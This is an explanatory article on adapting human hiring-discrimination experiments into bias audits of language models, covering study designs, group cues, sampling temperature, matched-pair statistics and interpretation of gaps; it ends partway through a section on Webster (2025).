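# Using human hiring-preference vignette studies to test bias in language models

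## How experiments on people measure hiring preferences

Most researchers define hiring discrimination as an employer treating applicants from one group less favourably than otherwise identical applicants from another. Social scientists measure it with experiments in which they show employers fictitious applicants who differ in a chosen feature, such as ethnic group or gender, and compare the responses. The method goes back at least to British studies from 1970. Since 2023, researchers have given the same kind of task to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to find out whether the models favour some groups and how they compare with human recruiters. These studies take their logic and most of their vocabulary from the experiments on people.

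### Why researchers invent the applicants

Employment records can't reliably isolate discrimination, as Bertrand and Duflo (2016) explain in *Field Experiments on Discrimination*. A researcher using them compares Black and white workers with the same schooling and experience, and attributes any remaining difference in pay or hiring to discrimination. But employers see things that the records omit, such as a reference or a candidate's manner in an interview. If those things differ between the groups, a gap can appear even where the employer never considered race. Adding more controls can make the estimate worse. Workers who expect discrimination may choose industries with little of it, so a comparison within industries can show no gap even though discrimination shaped where people work. Controlling for schooling creates a similar problem, because discrimination may already have affected how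 much schooling people got.

Random assignment avoids this problem. The researcher writes a résumé and then randomly assigns a name to it. The name is the group cue, the detail that signals group membership to the reader. The same résumé goes out under either a name common among white Americans or one common among Black Americans, so across many applications the two sets match, on average, in everything else the employer can see. Any difference in response beyond sampling error is the effect of the cue. Researchers usually report this effect as a callback gap, which is the invitation rate for one group minus the rate for the other, in percentage points.

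A callback gap does not show the employer's motive. Economists separate taste-based discrimination, in which an employer dislikes dealing with a group, from statistical discrimination, in which an employer who knows little about a person relies on beliefs about the group's average productivity. Both produce a gap, and Bertrand and Duflo concede that researchers have mostly struggled to tell them apart with field experiments.

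### Three designs

The in-person audit seems to be the oldest design. Researchers match two people on everything but the trait of interest, train them to behave alike, and send both to apply for the same job. Bertrand and Duflo describe an audit in which two male and two female students applied for jobs waiting tables at 65 restaurants in Philadelphia. The offers favoured men at expensive restaurants and women at cheap ones.

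In a correspondence experiment, researchers send fictitious written applications to real vacancies, instead of sending actors, and count the replies. Many authors loosely call this an audit study as well. A vignette study, also known as a factorial survey, takes place outside the labour market. Respondents fill in a questionnaire in which they judge vignettes, short descriptions of a fictitious applicant and job whose details the researcher varies at random.

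| Design | Who decides | Do they know it is a test? | What the researcher records |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-person audit | An employer who meets a trained actor | No | Interviews and job offers |
| Correspondence experiment | An employer with a real vacancy who reads a fictitious application | No | Whether the employer makes contact |
| Vignette study | A survey respondent, often someone with hiring experience | Yes, though the researcher usually hides which detail matters | Ratings or choices, and often the reasons for them |

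*Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) gives three reasons for using résumés instead of actors. First, no two actors are identical, however well the researchers match them. Second, actors know the purpose of the study, and those who expect discrimination may behave in a way that produces it. Third, actors are expensive, so a study can afford only a few pairs, and a single mismatched pair can strongly affect the result.

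### Two correspondence experiments

Bertrand and Mullainathan ran their experiment from July 2001 to May 2002, according to Chicago Booth's *Racial Bias in Hiring*. They sent nearly 5,000 résumés in response to over 1,300 advertisements in the Boston Globe and the Chicago Tribune for sales, administrative, clerical and customer service jobs. Most employers received two stronger and two weaker résumés, with an African-American-sounding name on one of each pair. The researchers took the names from Massachusetts birth certificates of 1974 to 1979, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped names, such as Maurice and Jerome, that were distinctively African-American in the records but that many people did not read that way.

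Applicants with white-sounding names needed to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and applicants with African-American-sounding names about 15. A white-sounding name raised callbacks as much as eight additional years of experience. Stronger résumés drew nearly 30 percent more callbacks than weaker ones for white-sounding names, but the gain was smaller for African-American-sounding names.

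Kline, Rose and Walters reported a correspondence experiment roughly seventeen times as large in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). They aimed to apply to 125 entry-level vacancies, each in a different county, at each of 108 very large companies. They sent each vacancy up to eight applications, in pairs with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name. They also randomised sex, age and several other characteristics, and recorded whether the employer tried to contact the applicant by any method within 30 days.

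Employers contacted 25.1 percent of the applicants with white names and 23.0 percent of those with Black names. The main estimate of the gap, 2.1 percentage points, comes from a regression that holds the other randomised characteristics, the region and the wave of the experiment constant. The paper also reports a gap of 1.6 points from a separate regression, but this applies only to a baseline applicant, a man under 40 with no associate degree, club or pronouns on the résumé.

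The results of the two experiments differ much more in relative terms than in percentage points. White names drew 50 percent more callbacks in the first experiment and about 9 percent more contacts in the second. The gap was about three percentage points in the first, where one in ten got a callback against one in fifteen, and two points in the second. Employers in the second experiment contacted nearly three times as large a share of applicants, so a similar gap in points is a smaller relative difference. Kline and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of recent US experiments in which white applicants typically received 36 percent more callbacks, and they suggest that very large firms may discriminate less than others.

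Kline and colleagues designed the experiment mainly to measure how much companies differ. A company's measured gap reflects chance as well as discrimination, so the measured gaps would vary even if all 108 companies were alike. After subtracting the variance due to sampling error, the researchers found a standard deviation between companies of 1.9 points for race, almost as large as the average gap. The fifth of companies with the largest gaps accounted for 46 percent of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Using a method that limits the expected share of false accusations to 5 percent, the researchers classified 23 companies as discriminating against applicants with Black names.

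By contrast, the average gap between men and women was almost zero, but the gap's standard deviation across firms was 2.7 points because some firms favoured men and others favoured women.

Even within a firm, an average can arise in more than one way. A gap of two points may come from many jobs with slight discrimination or from a few with a great deal. Eight applications per job are too few to settle which, but they do yield a floor. If $\Delta$ is the mean gap across jobs and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the gap across jobs, the share of jobs that discriminate must be at least

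$$\frac{\Delta^2}{\Delta^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

With a mean of 2.0 points and a standard deviation of 7.3, the share is at least about 7 percent and could be much higher.

### What a vignette study adds

A correspondence experiment yields only a yes or no for each application, without an explanation. Researchers can ask for more in a vignette study because respondents have agreed to answer questions. Van Borm and Baert (2022) ran one, reported in *Diving in the Minds of Recruiters*, to look for the gender stereotypes behind hiring decisions. They used Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in research, to recruit 290 people in the United States with hiring experience.

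Each respondent imagined being a recruiter for one of twelve jobs, ranging from welder to human resource manager, and gave a second opinion on five applicants whom a colleague had supposedly interviewed. Each vignette was a small table describing an applicant by five attributes, or features that varied between applicants: name, which signalled both gender and race; commuting distance; experience in the occupation; any employment gap and its reason; and extracurricular activities. The name had twelve possible values, or levels, and the other attributes had four each, so 3,072 different applicants were possible. Van Borm and Baert used an algorithm to select 400 that would still let them estimate the effect of every attribute and of every pair of attributes together.

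Varying many attributes at once shows how much a group cue matters next to ordinary qualifications and makes the purpose of the study harder to guess. Respondents first rated, from 0 to 10, how likely they were to invite the applicant to the next round. They then rated 21 statements about the applicant, such as how assertive or supportive the applicant seemed and whether the respondent would like to work with them.

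Women and men received similar invitation ratings overall. A long commute, a lack of experience and an employment gap all lowered the rating, and volunteering raised it. Respondents' answers to the 21 statements did differ by the candidate's gender. They saw women as more social, supportive, creative and open, but also as less assertive, physically weaker and more likely to be absent because of childcare. About one of the 21 statements would pass the usual 5 percent significance test by chance, so the weaker results should be treated with some caution (the one on assertiveness is right at the threshold), but too many passed for chance to explain them all.

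Van Borm and Baert conclude that favourable and unfavourable perceptions cancelled out. This is plausible, and no correspondence experiment could have suggested it. It remains an interpretation because the analysis relates gender to the invitation and to each perception, but does not measure how much each perception affected the decision.

Respondents who know they are in a study may also give the answers they think are proper. Van Borm and Baert included a standard questionnaire that measures this tendency and removed the people with high scores, along with those who misread the names, which cut the sample from 403 to 290. When they narrowed the sample further to the people least inclined to give such answers, several of the favourable views of women weakened and the greater willingness to work with women disappeared, but the unfavourable views mostly remained. More broadly, researchers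 disagree about whether vignette answers match what recruiters do with real vacancies, and Van Borm and Baert regard correspondence experiments as the better measure of how much discrimination there is.

### Sector and group membership

Group membership and sector matter especially when researchers compare settings. Group membership is the social category, such as a gender or an ethnic group, that the reader infers from the cue. Researchers can randomise only the cue, so careful studies test beforehand which category people infer from each name. Sector describes the job, and can mean whether the employer is public or private, or the industry, such as banking or retail.

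Group and sector interact if the callback gap between groups depends on the sector. The size of the interaction is the gap in one sector minus the gap in another. Kline and colleagues estimated an average racial gap of 4.0 percentage points among car dealers and related services and 1.0 among banks and credit firms, a difference of three points. Industry accounted for roughly half of the variation between firms in both the racial and the gender gap. The gender gap reversed direction, from a 6.1-point disadvantage for men in clothing stores to a 3.4-point disadvantage for women in durable-goods wholesale. A study that reported only the overall average would have found no gender gap. However, these two gender estimates come from only four clothing retailers and two wholesalers.

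In an earlier experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan could not distinguish the racial gaps in different industries and occupations from one another. They also found gaps no smaller among federal contractors than among other employers, whereas the later experiment found smaller gaps among contractors. The size of the studies may explain part of the disagreement, because interactions, meaning differences in the gap between groups of employers, are hard to detect. With the sample split evenly between two sectors, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of the overall gap, so equal precision takes four times as many applications.

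There are also substantive reasons to expect interactions. Racial gaps were larger in industries with a lot of customer contact, which fits the idea that employers expect customers to be prejudiced. They were smaller at firms with centralised recruiting, perhaps because rules there replace managers' discretion. If so, gaps might also be smaller in public employment, where formal hiring rules are common.

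A correspondence experiment alone cannot show whether such explanations are right, because it randomises the name but not the employer, and car dealers differ from banks in many ways besides their industry. In a vignette study, the researcher can randomise the job as well. Van Borm and Baert did this and found no sign that women's invitation ratings depended on whether the job was typically male or female, though with 1,450 ratings in total they could have missed a modest interaction.

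### Language models in brief

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It writes an answer by repeatedly predicting a token and adding it to the text. The text a user supplies is called the prompt. *Supplemental Material for “Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities”* includes a complete hiring prompt that Gaebler, Goel and colleagues gave to eleven models available in 2024. The prompt describes a teaching post, supplies an applicant's résumé and interview transcript, and asks for a one-paragraph summary followed by ratings from 1 to 5. The last rating is on whether to hire the applicant.

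A language model can give different ratings in response to the same prompt. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible token, and the software draws one at random. A setting called the sampling temperature controls how random the draw is. For example, if the model puts 75 percent on the rating "4" and 25 percent on "3", the odds are three to one. At temperature 1 the software uses those odds. At temperature T it raises them to the power 1/T, so at 0.5 they become nine to one, and as the temperature approaches zero the chance of drawing "4" approaches 100 percent. Gaebler and colleagues left the temperature at its default and found in preliminary runs that ratings of the same applicant varied by around half a point, so they needed many ratings to detect differences between groups of a tenth of a point.

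A model trained only to predict text will continue a prompt, but the continuation may not be a useful reply. Developers therefore add post-training, in which the model learns to follow instructions, and what to avoid or decline, from example answers and ratings of its own answers. A model's hiring rating can reflect both patterns in the original training text and its developer's decisions about how it should answer.

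## How a human hiring vignette is turned into a test of a language model

In a model audit, a language model makes the hiring decision in place of an employer or a survey respondent. The researcher has to put into text everything the employer would have seen or known, then convert the model's reply into a decision. Most of the steps have a counterpart in human studies, but researchers often have to handle them differently.

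### Choosing a study and rebuilding its materials

Researchers often start from a published experiment because it provides a human result for comparison. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) rebuilt the large correspondence experiment by Kline and colleagues to test fourteen models. They drew about 6,000 entry-level American job postings from a commercial database, matching the original mix of firms. For each posting, they generated four pairs of applicants, following the original instructions for building résumés.

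The copy is close but not exact. The employers in the original experiment had a vacancy to fill and other applicants to consider. The model received one applicant at a time, as a list of data fields, with no limit on how many it could invite. It also received the firm, job title, location and date of the posting, but no description of the work. Gao and colleagues call this a correspondence audit, but in these respects it is closer to a vignette study.

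Human respondents may judge applicants in much the same way whether or not the vacancy is real. Gutfleisch, Samuel and Sacchi (2021) asked respondents in Luxembourg to judge hypothetical applicants for either a current vacancy at their company or a hypothetical job, and found little difference. But the applicants were hypothetical in both versions, so the study can't show how recruiters treat applicants they believe are real.

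An earlier adaptation, *Computer says 'no'* (Lippens, 2023), kept more detail about the job. It paired the text of each of 1,920 vacancies from the Flemish public employment service with 18 CVs that differed only in the applicant's name. GPT-3.5, then the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, scored all 34,560 combinations in about eight hours. In a field experiment, a researcher who sends one employer several applications has to make them look different, or the employer may notice the test. Lippens sent the model each application in a separate request that included nothing from the others, so everything except the name could stay the same.

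Some researchers now use a language model to write the applicants' résumés, even when people will judge them. For *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*, Stephany, Teutloff and Leone (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to write résumés that 1,725 people with hiring experience then judged. A model asked to write the same résumé for a man and a woman may also change the qualifications. To prevent this, *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by staff of the recruitment company ManpowerGroup, uses two steps. A model first writes a résumé with no name, age or other sign of identity, then adds the identity details without changing the rest. The paper also recommends using a model from a different family to judge the résumés, in case a model favours its own style.

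To check that the qualifications haven't changed, Yashwant and colleagues compare how closely the two versions of the résumé match the job description. But they use the same matching score that the audit is testing for bias, so a difference could mean either that the qualifications changed or that the score is biased. Human judges avoid this problem. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit that adds or removes single qualifications, had fifteen experts check whether the edited résumés suited the jobs, with average agreement of 81 percent.

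### Inserting the group cue

The simplest cue is a name. Gao et al. and Lippens changed only the name, and they took their names from earlier experiments and surveys, many of which had tested the names on people. An audit needs more than one or two names per group, because with so few it could easily mistake the effect of a name for the effect of a group. Lippens found larger differences between names within a group than between groups. Two names for Central African men differed by 7 points on a 100-point scale, whereas the largest average difference between any group and Dutch-named applicants was 2.4 points. Some of the spread between names is due to chance, since each full name appeared only about 43 times on average.

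Real résumés reveal identity in other ways too. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, produced twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two genders and six ethnic groups. They varied the name, honorific, pronouns, a line about affiliations and languages, and a few descriptive words, such as "empathetic" for women and "decisive" for men.

Changing the wording along with the name is more realistic, but it makes the result harder to interpret, because a recruiter might regard decisiveness as a qualification. Keita and colleagues therefore ran a further experiment with 300 résumés in which they also paired the male name line with the female wording and the reverse. Where they could detect an effect of the name, honorific and pronouns on the estimated salary, it made up roughly a third to three fifths of the gender gap, and the wording made up the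 rest. A study that changed everything together could not be compared with a human experiment that changed only names.

A model may also fail to read a cue as the researcher intended. Bertrand and Mullainathan tested the names in their study on people, and researchers can run the same kind of test on models. When Keita and colleagues did so, four models identified the ethnicity in the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost every time, but in the Native American versions only 48 percent of the time and in the white versions only 8 percent. When the models failed, they mostly answered that they could not tell. That study may therefore compare applicants with a stated ethnicity to applicants without one.

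### Writing the role and fixing the answer

Human studies either recruit people with hiring experience or ask respondents to imagine that they are recruiters. In a model audit, the prompt gives the model a persona to adopt. Gao and colleagues' prompt begins "You are an HR hiring manager screening a job application". Keita and colleagues wrote two personas: a recruiter who works under time pressure and has no training in avoiding bias, and a senior expert who has had fairness training and uses standard frameworks. The gender gap in salary estimates was larger under the senior persona for some models and smaller for others, so the choice of persona can affect the results even in a study that uses only one.

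The researcher then has to choose what the model should return.

| Answer format | Counterpart in a human study | What the researcher compares |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Whether an employer contacts the applicant | Invitation rates |
| Score | A rating of how likely an invitation is | Average scores |
| Ranking | An ordered shortlist | Average positions |
| Choice between two | A choice between two CVs shown side by side | How often each kind of applicant wins |
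| Salary | A proposed starting salary | Average amounts |

These formats can work differently with people and with models. Stephany and colleagues had each respondent make 10 to 15 choices between two CVs, for 22,195 comparisons in all. They argue that a forced choice makes people less likely to give socially acceptable answers, because they must trade one attribute against another. With a model, a direct comparison can reveal the purpose of the test. Lippens showed GPT-3.5 two nearly identical candidates, one Dutch and one Black American, and it correctly identified ethnic background as a difference. It declined to evaluate them on that difference when told to, but it did score the candidates when they came in separate requests.

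A score is more sensitive than a yes or no, but it isn't a decision until someone sets a cutoff. GPT-3.5 gave a score of 70 to 42 percent of Lippens's applicants and exactly 50 to another 25 percent. With a cutoff of 50, almost 97 percent of them would have been invited, compared with around 20 percent in experiments on human recruiters. When nearly everybody passes, callback rates can barely differ between groups, so Lippens repeated the analysis at every cutoff from 1 to 100. Asking the model for a yes or no avoids this choice, but the cutoff is then implicit in the model's answers and may be just as far from a recruiter's.

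### Temperature, repeats and unusable answers

Temperature, a setting with no equivalent in human studies, can change the measured gap between applicants. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 90 percent for one applicant and 60 percent for the other. At temperature zero it invites both, so there is no gap. At temperature 1 it invites them 90 and 60 percent of the time, a gap of 30 points. If the probabilities are instead 51 and 49 percent, temperature zero turns a 2-point difference into an invitation for one applicant and a rejection for the other.

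Researchers have not agreed on a temperature setting. Gao and colleagues used zero throughout and also switched off the hidden reasoning that some models produce before answering. Keita and colleagues used 0.5 for four models and zero for a fifth. Lippens used zero for about 60 percent of the requests and values up to 1.5 for the others. The most useful setting is probably the one employers use, if the researcher can find out what it is.

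Answers at temperature zero can still vary slightly, although Gao and colleagues describe them as deterministic. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, requested every score three times at temperature zero, and the scores varied in 2.48 percent of cases, by at most one point out of ten. *Can AI Judge You?* used 20 requests per résumé, also at temperature zero. A researcher can't repeat the same request with a recruiter, who would remember the applicant. Human studies instead use many respondents, each of whom judges a few vignettes.

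Some model replies contain no usable answer. In a correspondence experiment, silence counts as no callback, and in a survey, researchers drop respondents who fail attention checks. In a model audit, the researcher needs a rule for each kind of reply. Gao and colleagues searched the reply for the first "yes" or "no" and excluded the applicant if neither appeared. When Keita and colleagues asked for a salary, they accepted a single figure or the midpoint of a range. They treated refusals, open-ended answers such as "at least" some amount, and implausible figures as missing. They never filled in missing values, and they left a matched pair out of a comparison if one half was missing.

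Dropping unusable answers is safe only if they are unrelated to the applicant's group. If a model declines to judge some applicants from one group whom it would otherwise have rejected, leaving out the pairs that include them makes the gap between groups look smaller. An audit should therefore report the rate of unusable answers for each group.

### Analysing a factorial design

When a study varies the group and the sector independently, the usual analysis is a regression with an interaction. Let $y$ be 1 if the model invites the applicant and 0 if it does not. Let *group* be 0 for group A and 1 for group B, and let *sector* be 0 for a public job and 1 for a private one. Leaving out the random error, the equation is

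$$y = b_0 + b_1\,\text{group} + b_2\,\text{sector} + b_3\,(\text{group} \times \text{sector}).$$

Here $b_0$ is the invitation rate for group A in the public sector, and $b_1$ is the difference between the groups in that sector. The coefficient $b_2$ is the change in group A's rate from the public to the private sector. The interaction $b_3$ is the difference between the groups in the private sector minus their difference in the public sector.

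Suppose a model invites both groups 60 percent of the time in the public sector, but in the private sector it invites 60 percent of group A and 50 percent of group B. Then $b_0$ is 0.60, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are zero, and $b_3$ is −0.10. With equal numbers of vignettes in each cell, the overall rates are 60 percent for group A and 55 percent for group B. The average gap is therefore 5 points, although there is no gap in the public sector and a 10-point gap in the private sector.

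In this example $b_1$ is zero, but it describes only the public sector, so it is not the overall gap. The average gap depends on the mix of jobs in the vignettes as well as on the model. If four fifths of the vignettes had described public jobs, the average gap would have been 2 points with no change in the model's behaviour. An average from a model is therefore comparable with an average from recruiters only if both judged a similar mix of jobs.

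### Analysing matched pairs

In a paired design, two applications differ only in the group cue. If the model invites both applicants or rejects both, the pair adds nothing to the gap. What matters are the discordant pairs, in which the two applicants receive different decisions. If $b$ pairs favour group A, $c$ pairs favour group B, and there are $n$ pairs in total, then the callback gap in percentage points is

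$$100 \times \frac{b-c}{n}.$$

McNemar's test asks whether the discordant pairs are too lopsided to be chance. If the cue had no effect, each of them would be equally likely to favour either group, like the toss of a fair coin. The version that Gao and colleagues use is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}.$$

The 1 in the numerator is a continuity correction, which adjusts for using a continuous distribution to approximate whole-number counts. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 percent level.

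If 12 of 100 pairs favour group A, 4 favour group B and 84 are not discordant, the gap is 8 percentage points and the statistic is $7^2/16 = 49/16 = 3.06$, below the threshold. Without the correction, the statistic would be $64/16 = 4.00$, above the threshold.

So the conclusion depends on the version of the test. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared several versions in 9,595 scenarios with no true difference. A test at the 5 percent level should give a false positive at most 5 percent of the time. The corrected version did so only 1.9 percent of the time on average, so it also misses many real differences. The uncorrected version averaged 4.3 percent and never exceeded 5.4 percent. An exact version, which calculates the coin-toss probabilities directly, gave false positives about as rarely as the corrected one.

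Fagerland and colleagues advise against reporting either the exact test or the corrected test because both are cautious, although Yashwant and colleagues use the exact test below 25 discordant pairs and the corrected test otherwise. One of the tests Fagerland and colleagues recommend instead is the mid-p test, which is the exact test but counts only half the probability of the observed result. For the split of 12 to 4, the exact p-value is 0.077 and the mid-p value is 0.049. Evidence this close to the 0.05 threshold is weak whichever test the researcher uses, and it is best to choose the test before seeing the answers. The correction makes little difference with more than 500 discordant pairs per model, as Gao and colleagues had.

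### Why repeated requests are not new observations

Suppose the researcher submits the same 100 pairs ten times at temperature zero and gets the same answers each time. The dataset now has 1,000 pairs, and the model favours group A in 120 of them and group B in 40. The gap is still 8 points, but the corrected statistic rises from 3.06 to 39. The result looks overwhelming even though the researcher has learned nothing new about how the model treats other résumés.

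McNemar's test assumes that each pair is a separate piece of evidence, and repeats of the same pair are not. With $m$ repeats of each pair and a correlation of $\rho$ between the repeats, the variance of the estimated gap is larger than the simple formula implies by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With 20 repeats per pair and a correlation of 0.9 between repeats, the design effect is 18.1, so 2,000 answers about 100 pairs provide about as much information as 110 independent answers. Repeats reduce the noise in each answer, which helps if the model's answers vary a lot, but new résumés and vacancies usually add more information.

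The same problem arises in a milder form when different applicants apply for the same job. If a model is close to the line between yes and no for a vacancy, several of the pairs for that vacancy may be discordant. Researchers deal with this by clustering, which treats all the answers about one vacancy as a single unit when they calculate the margin of error. Gao and colleagues did this with a bootstrap. They drew 6,006 postings at random from their original 6,006, allowing repeats, and kept all four pairs for each posting drawn. They did this 2,000 times, recalculating the gap each time, and took the range that contained the middle 95 percent of the results. As a check, they averaged the four differences within each posting and analysed each average as a single observation, which hardly changed their conclusions.

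Lippens also clustered by vacancy, as researchers do in human correspondence experiments, where one employer often receives several applications. In a human vignette study, the natural cluster is the respondent, because some recruiters are more generous than others. In Keita and colleagues' study, the natural cluster was the candidate, because all twelve versions of a résumé share one work history.

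### A full factorial study of freelancers

Hoffmann and colleagues, who work at Malt, a large European freelance marketplace, used a factorial design to estimate how much weight a model gives to each attribute. They chose freelance full-stack developers in France, about 90 percent of whom have male first names.

Their profiles varied in technical skills, years of experience, daily rate, reputation on the platform, education, willingness to work full-time or on site, and the size and industry of a former employer. The name suggested a European man, a European woman or an Arab man. They left out Arab women because there were so few among the platform's developers. They report 10,800 profiles covering every combination, but the levels they list would give 21,600, so they may have held one attribute fixed. The project descriptions, or briefs, varied in the client's gender, company size, and whether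 the work was on site and full-time, which made 16 briefs.

Pairing every profile with every brief gave 172,800 cases. Working in French, Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model used on the platform, rated the probability of hiring in each case from 0 to 10 and gave a short justification. Human studies can rarely cover so many cases. If each recruiter judged 15, it would take 11,520 recruiters to cover them all once. For the same reason, Van Borm and Baert used only a fraction of their possible applicants.

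The researchers averaged the three scores for each case and estimated the weights by regression, clustering by brief. The reference profile was a European man with a master's degree, a strong reputation and a perfect match to the brief.

| Difference from the reference profile | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Less experience than the brief requires | −2.25 |
| No projects, rating or badge on the platform | −1.2 |
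| Skills far from those required | −0.7 |
| Daily rate above or below the client's target | −0.3 to −0.6 |
| Prefers remote work when the job is on site | −0.5 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |
| European woman's name | +0.002, not significant |
| Arab man's name | +0.001, not significant |

A weighted sum of the attributes accounted for 90 percent of the variation in scores. The average effects of gender and ethnicity were negligible compared with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. The model also penalized low daily rates, which is more surprising because a client would normally prefer to pay less. In its justifications, the model sometimes treated a low rate as a sign of inexperience.

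The interactions show that the gaps between groups varied with the applicant's profile and the type of job. An Arab man's profile that matched the brief perfectly scored 0.026 points lower than the same profile with a European man's name. But the penalty for too little experience was 0.071 points smaller for Arab men, so among inexperienced applicants they scored about 0.045 points higher than European men. Their penalty for having no reputation was 0.068 points larger, which put them about 0.094 points behind among newcomers to the platform. Women lost less than men for inexperience and more for asking a low rate. Women and Arab men also scored slightly lower when the contract was remote.

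Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that the model applies "fundamentally different evaluation criteria" to different groups. That seems too strong for effects of a few hundredths of a point, which would matter only between applicants who are almost tied. The margins of error are also calculated from only 16 clusters, and clustered standard errors are often too small when there are so few.

Two further checks give more reason for concern. The researchers repeated the study for writers of search-optimised web content, an occupation with more women than men on the platform, and the model gave women significantly lower scores on average and Arab men slightly higher ones. They also had the model rank developers in groups of three. Skills became far more important, and names and education carried a larger share of the total weight than when the model scored each profile alone. Part of this may be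 arithmetic, because the shares must sum to one and the weight on experience fell. The ranking prompt in the appendix is identical to the scoring prompt, apparently by mistake, so readers can't see what the model was asked to do.

Hoffmann and colleagues propose, but did not run, a matching study in which recruiters judge the same profiles. They would use incentivised résumé rating, in which recruiters know that the applicants are fictitious but have a reason to answer truthfully, because the researchers later use their ratings to recommend real candidates to them. The same regression would then estimate the recruiters' weights, which could be compared with the model's. Recruiters could rate only a small sample of the 172,800 cases, which would be enough to estimate the large weights on experience and reputation but probably not interactions of a few hundredths of a point.

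## What a difference between groups does and does not show

A gap in a matched experiment shows that the group cue changed some decisions, but not why the cue mattered, whether the screener picks good candidates, or what would happen to real applicants, who differ in more than a name. A claim that a model is "less biased" than recruiters could be about any of these, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

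### Dislike and guesswork

Gary Becker's theory of taste-based discrimination, from 1957, explains a gap by the employer's dislike of the group. In the theory of statistical discrimination, which Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow developed in the early 1970s, employers instead combine what the résumé tells them with what they believe about the group. In a simple version, their estimate of an applicant's productivity is

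$$w \times \text{résumé signal} + (1-w) \times \text{believed group average},$$

where $w$ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the résumé is more informative.

Suppose two résumés both indicate a productivity of 8, and the employer believes that the two groups average 6 and 5. If the employer gives the résumés a weight of $w = 0.5$, the estimates are 7 and 6.5. With fuller résumés and $w = 0.9$, they are 7.8 and 7.7, so the gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1. But a dislike of one group would disadvantage its applicant by the same amount however much the employer knew.

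It is unclear whether a language model can dislike anyone, and a matched experiment could not settle the question. *JobFair* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) avoids it by defining statistical and taste-based bias by the model's behaviour. A bias is statistical if it changes with the amount of other information about the applicant, and taste-based if it stays constant.

They took 300 résumés from healthcare, finance and construction, removed every sign of gender, and made three versions of each, with the line "Gender: Male", the line "Gender: Female", or neither. Ten models from 2023 and 2024 scored each version from 0 to 10, and the researchers ranked the three versions by score. They repeated this with about 10, 40 and 60 percent of each résumé's content and fitted the equation

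$$D_{it} = \alpha_i + \beta \log(I_{it}) + u_{it}.$$

Here $D_{it}$ is the male version's rank minus the female version's rank for résumé $i$ at length $t$, so a positive value means the male version ranked lower. $I_{it}$ is the number of words, and $u_{it}$ is random error. Wang and colleagues interpret $\beta$ as the statistical part of the bias and $\alpha_i$ as the taste-based part.

All ten models ranked the female versions higher on average, and for seven the difference was significant in at least one industry. Résumé length did not significantly affect the gap in eight of the ten models, so Wang and colleagues classify those models' bias as taste-based. The method can detect an effect of length, since GPT-4o's gap changed with résumé length when they varied the applicant's distance from work or recent employment instead of gender.

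Still, "taste-based" seems too strong. The test may have missed an effect of résumé length, especially with such a strict significance threshold. A belief about a group may also concern something that no résumé mentions. The recruiters in Van Borm and Baert's study expected women to be absent more often because of childcare, and a gap caused by such a belief would stay the same regardless of résumé length.

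There is also a problem with $\alpha_i$, which is the predicted gap for a one-word résumé because the logarithm of 1 is zero. Wang and colleagues report $\alpha = -0.165$ and $\beta = 0.0383$ for Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, and interpret these values as a taste-based bias against women. But if the logarithm is natural, the predicted gap at 500 words is about +0.07, a slight disadvantage for men. The test is better at answering the practical question of whether an employer could reduce the gap by giving the model more information. For most of these models, the answer was apparently no.

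### Averages, spread and instability

Wang and colleagues call a difference in average outcomes between groups level bias, and a difference in the variance of outcomes spread bias. Suppose a model gives every woman 7 out of 10, but gives half the men 5 and the other half 9. Both groups average 7, so there is spread bias but no level bias. An employer who invites everyone scoring at least 8 will invite half the men and none of the women. With a cutoff of 6, the employer will invite half the men and all the women. Groups with equal average scores can therefore have different invitation rates, and the cutoff can determine which group is invited less often.

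None of the ten models showed spread bias. However, each model scored each version of a résumé only once, so the test measures how much scores vary between résumés and can't show whether a single applicant's score is less predictable for one gender.

An applicant's name can also affect individual results without favouring any group. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, studied hiring systems in which one model summarises the résumé and another judges the applicant. Four models wrote nearly a million summaries of synthetic résumés. Each résumé appeared under eight names that signalled a combination of race and gender. The first three sentences of a summary had to be factual, and the fourth explained how the applicant suited the job. Two models then rated the applicant's fit from 1 to 10.

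When the judges read the résumé, average ratings differed slightly between groups, with Black and Hispanic women near the top and white men at the bottom. When they read only the fourth sentence of the summary, these differences became negligible, but individual ratings became less stable. The same applicant's ratings under the eight names differed by at least two points in 14 percent of cases with one judge and 21 percent with the other. The figures for the résumé were 5 and 8 percent. When the judges read the whole summary, including its factual sentences, the figures were 6 and 8 percent, so the added instability mostly disappeared.

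Nghiem and colleagues call this "symmetric instability". No group's ratings were clearly more variable than another's, so it is not quite spread bias, although Hispanic and Asian names were often involved in the largest changes of wording. Much of the instability may have nothing to do with names. In 72 to 88 percent of the cases where a new name changed the wording of the fourth sentence unusually strongly, rerunning the model with the same name also changed it unusually strongly. An applicant who loses an interview this way has been treated arbitrarily, but mostly not because of their group. An audit can distinguish the effect of a name from this arbitrary variation only if it includes reruns with the name unchanged.

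### Equal treatment and good judgment

A screener that gives every applicant the same score shows no gap between groups, but it is useless for choosing among them. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, looked for this problem in eight free chatbot services, some of them in both a fast and a slow version. The first experiment used three fictitious résumés for senior jobs in finance, human resources and fraud prevention. Each service scored every résumé from 1 to 100 under 18 different names and with the name removed.

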